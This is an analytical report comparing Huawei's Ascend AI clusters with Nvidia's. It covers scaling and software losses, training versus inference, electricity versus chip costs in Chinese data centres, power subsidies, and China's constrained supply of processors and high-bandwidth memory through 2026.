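The number of cards is of little use for estimating compute unless the speed of each card is known. Li also presents immersion cooling as an advantage over air-cooled American data centres. It lowers a data centre's PUE but barely changes the energy the chips use per operation, and Nvidia's newest racks are liquid-cooled too.

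### What is lost as the number of chips grows

In training, each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before continuing. If a step takes one second of calculation and 0.2 seconds of exchange, the chips spend 83% of their time calculating. Twice as many chips would finish the calculation in half a second, but if the exchange still took 0.2 seconds, they would spend only 71% of their time calculating. The step would run 1.7 times as fast on twice the hardware, and the chips would still draw power while waiting. Engineers can reduce the waiting by overlapping part of the exchange with calculation, though this becomes harder as a cluster grows.

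This problem arises sooner with weaker chips. One NVL72 rack of B300s provides about 180 PFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Huawei would need about 330 Ascend 950s to match that speed, and its design puts 64 in each rack. Work that fits in one Nvidia rack must therefore be split across at least six Huawei racks.

In the 8,192-chip SuperPoD, 16 of these racks form a block, and another layer of switches connects eight blocks. Neighbouring chips have short, fast links, while traffic to distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The 1.0 terabyte per second in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and Epoch AI points out that a chip is not guaranteed that rate when sending to any particular chip. Nvidia's bandwidth also drops sharply, from 900 gigabytes per second inside a rack to 100 outside it, but far more computing takes place inside the rack.

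The optical links between chips add to a system's power use. Huawei says the new optical units in its 4,096-chip system replace 40,000 conventional transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode. That is about 134 watts per chip, so the older optics would have drawn at least that much. Huawei evidently thinks the power is worth saving even though China has plenty of electricity.

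More parts also mean more frequent failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. When a chip fails during training, the other chips usually have to stop, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then. Matching a GB200 cluster takes about 3.2 times as many 910Cs, so failures would come 3.2 times as often even if the chips were equally reliable. The 910Cs may be less reliable, since Blablová and Rahman describe China's domestic supply as high in defects. Huawei promises 99.8% availability for its 4,096-chip system, which allows about three minutes of downtime a day. That figure does not show how many interruptions make up those minutes or how much work a training run would lose to each.

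Software determines how much of the remaining speed is usable. Nvidia's CUDA, the software layer through which programs use its chips, came out in 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and other customers move their code. But Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, even with Huawei's engineers present, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. Software makes a large difference on any hardware. In one test of Nvidia's GB300 system, each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

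*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report on training a large Huawei model, gives rare figures for utilisation. The first version of the training system reached 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips, and an improved one reached 30.0% on about 6,000. At 30% utilisation, instead of the 40% in the earlier example, matching the 100,000 H100s would take about 169,000 Ascend 910Cs and 246 megawatts. A GB200 cluster at 40% would need about 80 megawatts, so the Ascend cluster would draw about three times as much power, rather than 2.3 times.

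### Why training suffers more than inference

Inference, which means running a finished model, avoids much of this trouble. An operator can run separate copies of the model on separate groups of chips. The groups do not have to wait for one another, and if one fails, the others can take over its queries. A cluster can therefore grow by adding groups, without a fast link between all of them. Decode also depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, which narrows the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

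Large domains can even be an advantage. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. For decode, Zuo and colleagues spread the model across so many Ascend chips that each of the two processors in a chip held just one expert. Each processor then had little to store and read, but the chips had to exchange many small messages, which CloudMatrix's network is well suited to carry.

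Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to divide their chips this way, using Huawei's for inference and keeping their Nvidia chips for training. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

Pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, usually takes the largest cluster and the longest run. Post-training refines the model's behaviour and can use fewer chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs post-trained one of DeepSeek's largest models, adjusting all of its parameters. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number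 of Chinese laboratories were trying to move earlier phases of training to domestic chips.

### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

The first such language model was reportedly iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. The strongest example since then is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's largest model, and *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes it as the largest model trained on Chinese chips up to then. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Meituan used no Nvidia hardware and that the model beat one of Google's leading models on some programming tests.

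In October iFlytek followed with Spark-X2.6, a 293-billion-parameter model that it says it developed on domestic computing infrastructure. People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) adds that the model runs on a domestic inference cluster of 10,000 cards. In November the state-owned carrier China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that China Telecom pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. LongCat-2.0 is more than five times as large, although Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese technology. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* notes that the researchers redesigned Xing4.1-Preview's architecture to suit the 910C.

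The claims about hardware rest mainly on the developers' own accounts, and outsiders cannot tell from a finished model which chips trained it. There is little reason to doubt that the models exist and work well, since anyone can download and test the open ones.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute. Xing4.1-Preview uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so processing a token takes far less compute than the full count suggests. The size of its cluster is a better guide. At 30% utilisation, 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, and would need about 600 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs passed in 2025. China Telecom has therefore shown that Huawei's chips can complete a serious pre-training run, but its cluster was too small for a run of the largest size. LongCat-2.0 may have used considerably more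 compute.

### How much of the loss Huawei can recover

Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, makes the same case for clusters as the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, but accepts that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's. Huawei has decades of experience in telecommunications networks, and independent analysts take the argument seriously. In InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*, Wang Shen of the research firm Omdia says the company is combining its strength in networking with China's power supply to offset weaker chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay about four years behind, but agrees that it competes best with large systems.

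Better software has already recovered part of the loss. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, raising utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0% cut the chips and power needed for a given training run by more than a third. The same improvement would reduce the power needed in the 100,000-H100 example from about 390 megawatts to 246. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar changes raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms for a smaller model. Further gains are likely as more laboratories use the chips and report problems to Huawei, which is how Nvidia's software improved. Most of these gains are specific to Ascend, so Nvidia's customers do not share them.

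Low-precision number formats offer another gain, because a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers take less energy to move. The 910C has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers and found about the same accuracy on 16 benchmarks. The Ascend 950 adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement in performance over two generations, partly by designing its chips around such formats.

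Nvidia has so far gained even more than Huawei from the same formats. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes the Ascend 950 a little under four times as fast and the B300 more than five times as fast. Nvidia also claims that its Rubin generation will deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that holds in practice, Huawei will need a similar improvement to keep the gap in energy efficiency from widening.

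Chinese laboratories are also redesigning their models to need less compute. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, released its M4 model in December 2026. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report its founder Yan Junjie's claim that changes to M4 and its hardware made the model 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. Yan still gave the model only 50 out of 100, and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

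## What cheap electricity is worth when chips are the main cost

A Huawei cluster draws two or three times as much power as an Nvidia cluster with the same compute, so its owner needs cheaper electricity to avoid a larger electricity bill. How much that bill matters depends on the owner's other costs.

### Where the money goes

An owner buys chips and buildings once but pays for electricity continually. To compare these costs, analysts multiply the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which spreads the price over the asset's life and adds the return investors expect. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year.

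Epoch AI's model describes a typical American site with 1 GW of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems. Building and equipping it costs $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The site has a PUE of 1.14 and draws 71% of its maximum power on average, so it uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590 million a year.

| Item | Billion dollars a year | Share |
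|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network, buildings, land, maintenance, staff and taxes | 2.8 | 33% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |

The servers cost almost nine times as much as the electricity, close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate that chips cost about ten times as much as power.

The investment firm Bernstein reaches a similar conclusion in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It estimates a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to AI chips, 13% to the network and almost a third to electrical and mechanical equipment. It puts the power bill higher, at $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that always runs at full power. About 29% of the spending goes to Nvidia's gross profit, which is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, enough to pay for 17 years of electricity in Epoch AI's model.

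Chinese sources often give electricity a far larger share. Dagong, a credit-rating agency, puts it at 60 to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI's figures are similar, with electricity making up about two-thirds of its site's $0.9 billion in annual operating costs. China Electronics News (2026) puts electricity at 60% of data-centre "spending", without specifying that this means operating costs only.

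### The break-even sum

Suppose the chips for an American data centre cost 10 units and its power costs 1. A Chinese competitor pays the same for chips per unit of compute, but uses 2.3 times as much electricity at half the price. Its power bill is 1.15 units, which is 15% higher, and its total cost is 11.15 units, which is 1.4% higher. Its power bill would be lower only if it paid less than 43% of the American price for electricity. For training at lower utilisation, where it would use about three times as much electricity, its total cost would be 4.5% higher at half the American price.

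The price of chips matters far more than the price of electricity. In this example, if Chinese chips cost 10% more per unit of compute, the total rises by 10.5% with half-price electricity. Free electricity would only just bring it back to the American level, so it could not make up for a larger chip premium.

The real premium seems to be much larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million and an NVL72 at $2.6 million. Dividing by peak 16-bit speed gives about $26,700 per PFLOP/s for Huawei and $14,400 for Nvidia, a gap of 85%. At that gap, China's total cost would be 79% higher than America's with half-price power and 68% higher with free power. These prices are uncertain because neither company publishes them. Bernstein's estimate of $3.4 million for the computing hardware in an Nvidia rack would reduce the gap to about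 41%, which is still four times what free electricity could offset.

ChinaTalk also compares whole 400-megawatt sites over three years. It assumes that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, and it estimates speed from memory bandwidth, a measure that favours Huawei. Adding up its figures for construction, hardware and electricity gives about $54,000 per PFLOP/s in China and $41,000 in the United States. Free electricity would lower the Chinese figure only to about $51,000, so ChinaTalk reasonably calls electricity a rounding error.

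It is less convincing when it predicts that the H200 would give China about as much compute per dollar as an American site gets. At its assumed price of $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, compute costs about $73,000 per PFLOP/s, more than with Huawei's system. On these figures, the H200 helps China by adding to its supply of chips, but at a high price.

Inefficient chips also make the building more expensive, because engineers size its transformers, backup generators and cooling for the power it draws. Matching 1 GW of Nvidia systems takes about 2.3 GW of Huawei's. At ChinaTalk's construction costs, the Chinese buildings would cost $13.8 billion and the American ones $10 billion, even though construction costs 40% less per megawatt in China. The difference is about $0.5 billion a year, compared with $0.09 billion from the 15% increase in the power bill.

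### Cheaper chips, longer lives and busier sites

Electricity takes a larger share of the cost if chips are cheap, last a long time or run constantly. Epoch AI calculates that its site would cost $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers and others, lists frequent upgrades as one reason AI data centers are expensive. Chips can often run longer than three years, but ChinaTalk notes that replacing them may be more economical by then.

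The table applies the earlier comparison (2.3 times the electricity at half the price) to variations on Epoch AI's site, excluding the larger building.

| Case | Electricity's share of yearly cost | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard site | 7% | +1.0% |
| Equipment lasts three years | 5% | +0.7% |
| Equipment lasts seven years | 8% | +1.3% |
| Servers at half price | 10% | +1.5% |
| Full power all year | 10% | +1.4% |
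| Seven years, half price and full power | about 16% | +2.3% |

When electricity makes up a larger share of the total cost, China's position here gets slightly worse, because its power bill is still the higher one. For inference, Huawei's power ratio is nearer 1.9 than 2.3, so at half the electricity price China's power bill would be 5% lower. That would reduce the total cost by less than 1%, even in the last case in the table. Inference sites also may not run constantly. ChinaTalk assumes that chips are in use about 40% of the time for inference and 80% for training.

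Cheap power is worth most to someone who already owns the chips. The purchase price no longer affects whether to keep them running, and electricity is about two-thirds of the remaining cost. A Chinese company with low-cost power can therefore keep using old Nvidia chips after an American owner would have replaced them.

### What electricity costs in each country

Half the American price is near the low end of what Chinese data centres pay. GlobalPetrolPrices' page *China electricity prices* lists an ordinary business tariff of 11.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, which is higher than the average Epoch AI uses for American data centres. The lower prices are in inland hubs, such as Qingyang in Gansu province and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports prices of 0.30 to 0.35 yuan in Ulanqab. China Electronics News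 reports 0.398 yuan in Qingyang, 0.2 to 0.3 yuan below prices in the east.

| Location and date | US cents per kilowatt-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American data-centre locations, 2024 | 8.3 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese businesses, June 2025 | 11.5 | *China electricity prices* |
| Eastern China, implied, 2026 | 9 to 10 | China Electronics News |
| Qingyang, 2026 | 5.9 | China Electronics News |
| Ulanqab, 2026 | 4.4 to 5.2 | Caixin |

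China Daily (2026) quotes a lower figure of about 3 cents for Chinese data centres, a third of the American cost. At that price, a site using 2.3 times as much electricity would pay 23% less for power and about 2% less for chips and power combined.

Industrial users in California pay three times as much for electricity as those in Texas, according to *Nominal electricity end-user prices for the industrial sector in selected regions*, a table from ACER, the European Union's energy regulator. An American company can therefore get part of the saving without going abroad.

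Electricity is cheap at Chinese data centre hubs partly because they are close to power stations. China Briefing puts grid charges at around 30% of an industrial customer's electricity cost, and a data centre beside a wind or solar farm can avoid some of them.

Some claims about the savings look too high. In Yicai's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, an Alibaba Cloud manager says locating in Ulanqab saves 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year. Caixin applies the figure to a 1 GW site, which it says uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. That would be a saving of 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about twice the price gap between Qingyang and the east. A gap of 0.2 to 0.3 yuan would save $260 million to $390 million a year, or 3 to 5% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's American site.

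Halving the price of power saves Epoch AI's site 3.5% of its yearly cost, but that saving disappears if idle chips reduce the site's work by about 4%. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how China has already had this problem. Reports of overcapacity soon followed the building boom under "Eastern Data, Western Computing".

### Discounts for data centres with Chinese chips

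Beijing's September 2025 ban on certain Nvidia chips raised power bills for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). In November the *Financial Times* reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) quotes the newspaper's explanation that companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running these chips.

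Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, drawing on the same report, identifies the provinces as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia and puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Separate cash payments were large enough to run a data centre for about a year. Domestic chips had raised power use by 30 to 50% compared with Nvidia's H20.

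With a full 50% discount, a company using 30 to 50% more electricity would still pay 25 to 35% less for it than before. But the discount didn't lower the price of Huawei's chips or cover the cost of moving software to them. Like SemiAnalysis, Trivium China thinks cheap power lets Huawei get by with less efficient systems.

Neither Beijing nor the three provinces appear to have announced whether the discounts tied to domestic chips continued in 2026. Data centres did get cheap power in other ways. Qingyang's price of 0.398 yuan is almost the same as the discounted price of 2025, but it comes from a direct connection to 2 GW of wind and solar plants. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, reports that the national energy plan released in June promotes such connections for the first time. Ma thinks Beijing wants data centres to absorb surplus renewable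 power. If Ma is right, a province might sell them cheap electricity because the power would otherwise go to waste, even if the low price makes little difference to the cost of AI.

Local subsidies also continued. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, offers computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for computing time. A full year's funding would cover the power bill of a 1 GW site for about three weeks.

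Beijing has a more direct way to create demand for Chinese chips. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reports that China has drafted a five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would use 80% domestic technology.

### Whether cheap power can win the market for AI services

In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) argues that China can win with cheap power even without the best chips. Xie expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel or aluminium. Competition would then push the price of tokens down to the cost of producing them, and Xie calls electricity the "dominant cost component". China's solar power cost about two cents per kilowatt-hour to generate in 2025, so data centres beside solar farms in western China should be able to undercut everyone else.

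The first part of the argument is plausible, but the cost breakdown contradicts the second. Huawei's own test of DeepSeek-R1 allows a rough check. At $8 million per CloudMatrix, each of the 384 chips costs about $20,800 including its share of the system, or $5,000 a year at Epoch AI's rate. A chip running continuously at 1,943 tokens per second produces about 61 billion tokens a year, so the hardware costs about 8 cents per million tokens. At 0.75 joules per token, a million tokens take about 0.21 kilowatt-hours. Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. That electricity costs about 1 cent in Ulanqab and 1.7 cents at the American average. The cheaper power saves 0.7 cents per million tokens, slightly less than a 10% cut in hardware prices would save.

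A Chinese energy executive's sales pitch supports the same conclusion. In Huanqiu's *算电协同”从技术突破变成了国家战略,电力有望实现量、价齐升* (2026), Yu Zhuyun, chairman of a renewable energy company, says that a kilowatt-hour worth 0.5 yuan can earn 10 yuan abroad if a computing centre uses it to produce tokens. Electricity would then be 5% of the selling price, leaving 95% to cover everything else, including the chips.

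Xie's argument works better when there is a glut of chips. Once a company has bought its chips, selling tokens for slightly more than the cost of electricity loses less money than leaving the chips idle. If many companies had spare chips, token prices could fall close to the cost of electricity, and the company with the cheapest power would last longest. But those prices would not cover the cost of the chips, so companies would have little reason to buy more. For China to benefit, it would also need spare chips, and MiniMax's founder was still describing a shortage in December 2026.

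Chinese companies have cheaper electricity but so far earn much less from AI than American companies. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Chinese models are priced lower, revenue understates how much people use them, but it still limits what the companies can spend on chips. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Part of that gap may exist because Chinese companies use state-backed data centres, whose cost does not appear in the companies' own spending.

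## How many AI chips China can make or obtain

China can use its spare electricity to add compute only as fast as it gets new chips. Most of those chips now come from Chinese factories. China gets the rest from abroad, by buying them under licence, smuggling them in or renting time on them in foreign data centres.

### Printing the processor

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A foundry, such as SMIC or TSMC, uses light to print dozens of copies of a processor on the wafer, then cuts it into separate pieces called dies. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Export controls keep SMIC from buying them, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which use a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine lines in one pass. Instead, SMIC prints a single layer in several passes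 with interlocking patterns. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process this decade, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per unit of area, about e^(−D × A) of the dies with area A will have no defects. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

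An Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while an Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The formula gives yields of 18% and 35%, so one wafer would supply about 7 pairs of working dies for the 910C or 25 for the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise yields, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 relies mostly on SMIC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire points out that the 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

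SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend processors. At 25 chips per wafer, a year's supply of 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 60,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, so the order would fill those production lines for about a month. Real yields may be worse, and makers of phone chips and rival AI chips want the same lines, but SMIC would still have a lot of spare capacity.

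Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from Taiwan's TSMC in violation of the export controls, enough to make about 1.4 million 910Cs. They expected Huawei to use up this stock by mid-2026.

### Why memory became the tightest step

To make HBM, a company prints ordinary memory dies, adds thousands of vertical connections through them and stacks eight or twelve together. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35% of the HBM dies from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable and that about 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly. Its overall yield would then be about 25%. If every layer carries the same risk, each has about a 96% chance of surviving assembly, and only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

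Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could make enough processors for Huawei to build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that the 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they expected from CXMT would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Chinese negotiators also seemed to see memory as the bottleneck, since they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

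The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took time to appear because Chinese companies had stockpiled it. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in between. The total stockpile came to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

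CXMT has been slow to fill the gap, partly because ordinary memory pays better. AI has caused a worldwide memory shortage, and a wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a higher margin. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, assuming the government pushes the company to make more HBM.

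Memory was still the main bottleneck in late 2026. In January, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3, the generation used in Nvidia's H100, that year. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the faster HBM3E. But in October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese memory maker had HBM in volume as of 25 November, though Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without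 naming the manufacturer.

Prices of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the AI chips that use it have risen sharply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, and reports that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory. The 96-gigabyte version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT takes four stacks, so its memory alone could cost $16,000. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) puts the 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) in September, 20 to 50% above its price two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the chip matched Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

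In the last step, packaging, a company mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience, and export controls restrict this step less than the earlier ones. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed. Each failure will waste more silicon and memory as Huawei puts more of both into a package.

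### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Because memory limits output, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
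| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. Half of these chips avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory, and another third depend on foreign HBM. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

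To compare Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI converts each chip's peak speed into H100-equivalents, using 8-bit numbers where the chip supports them.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Somala and Bye sum this up as one-fourth the chips at one-seventh the speed, or roughly 25 times less compute. The one-seventh figure compares the Ascend 950 with the B300 on 4-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same ratio. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is no more than 6% of Nvidia's. The gap in useful work is probably wider, because Huawei's software leaves more of each chip's peak speed unused. McGuire cites DeepSeek's finding that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed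 is 76% of the H100's.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei's four-year lag in both chip speed and total output to last until 2030. Nvidia released the B200 in late 2024, and Epoch AI's longer report projects that the first Ascend chip with a similar peak speed will be the 970, in late 2028.

Over that time, Huawei's weaker processors should become almost as large a cause of the gap as its limited memory supply. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its output would be almost 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that by 2028, as CXMT expands, Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM.

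### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only | |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
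| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, perhaps because some count only chips China could make by itself, while others include chips with TSMC processors and Samsung memory. Some of the gap may also come from mixing up years. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues give almost the same range for 2026, and only for chips with Chinese memory.

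Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM for 2026 is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted a year earlier. But they expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei still had some foreign HBM in 2026, and it built the prefill version of the 950 around slower memory. Its total output was therefore much higher than Patel and colleagues expected, although half of it is a more specialised chip.

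McGuire starts from public reports of Huawei's production and assumes steady growth, rather than counting memory. McGuire and Epoch AI still reach similar estimates of Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is so far ahead that doubling Huawei's output changes that share by only a few percentage points.

Other Chinese companies add to the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of Chinese chipmakers' AI compute, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country in 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon, its best-known domestic rival, are taking over the market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding production of their own chips. But these companies compete with Huawei for CXMT's limited supply of memory. Epoch AI expects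 Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

### Huawei's roadmap and LogicFolding

Huawei brought its plans forward in September 2026. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027. It says the chip will have 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times as fast as the 950DT's. The 960DT needs two to three times as much memory as a 950DT, depending on the version, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for at most half as many chips. Stan reports that Huawei has told customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China. Both companies say they comply with the rules.

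Huawei's earlier roadmap called for the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors in the same area. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from larger dies, more dies in each package and better design. Larger dies would bring back the yield problem that Huawei avoided with the 950.

For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking layers of processor circuits and joining them through tiny copper contacts. This fits more transistors in the same area and shortens the wires between them. Huawei reports that its 2026 phone processor, the first to use LogicFolding, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. By 2031, it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using 5 nm-class transistors.

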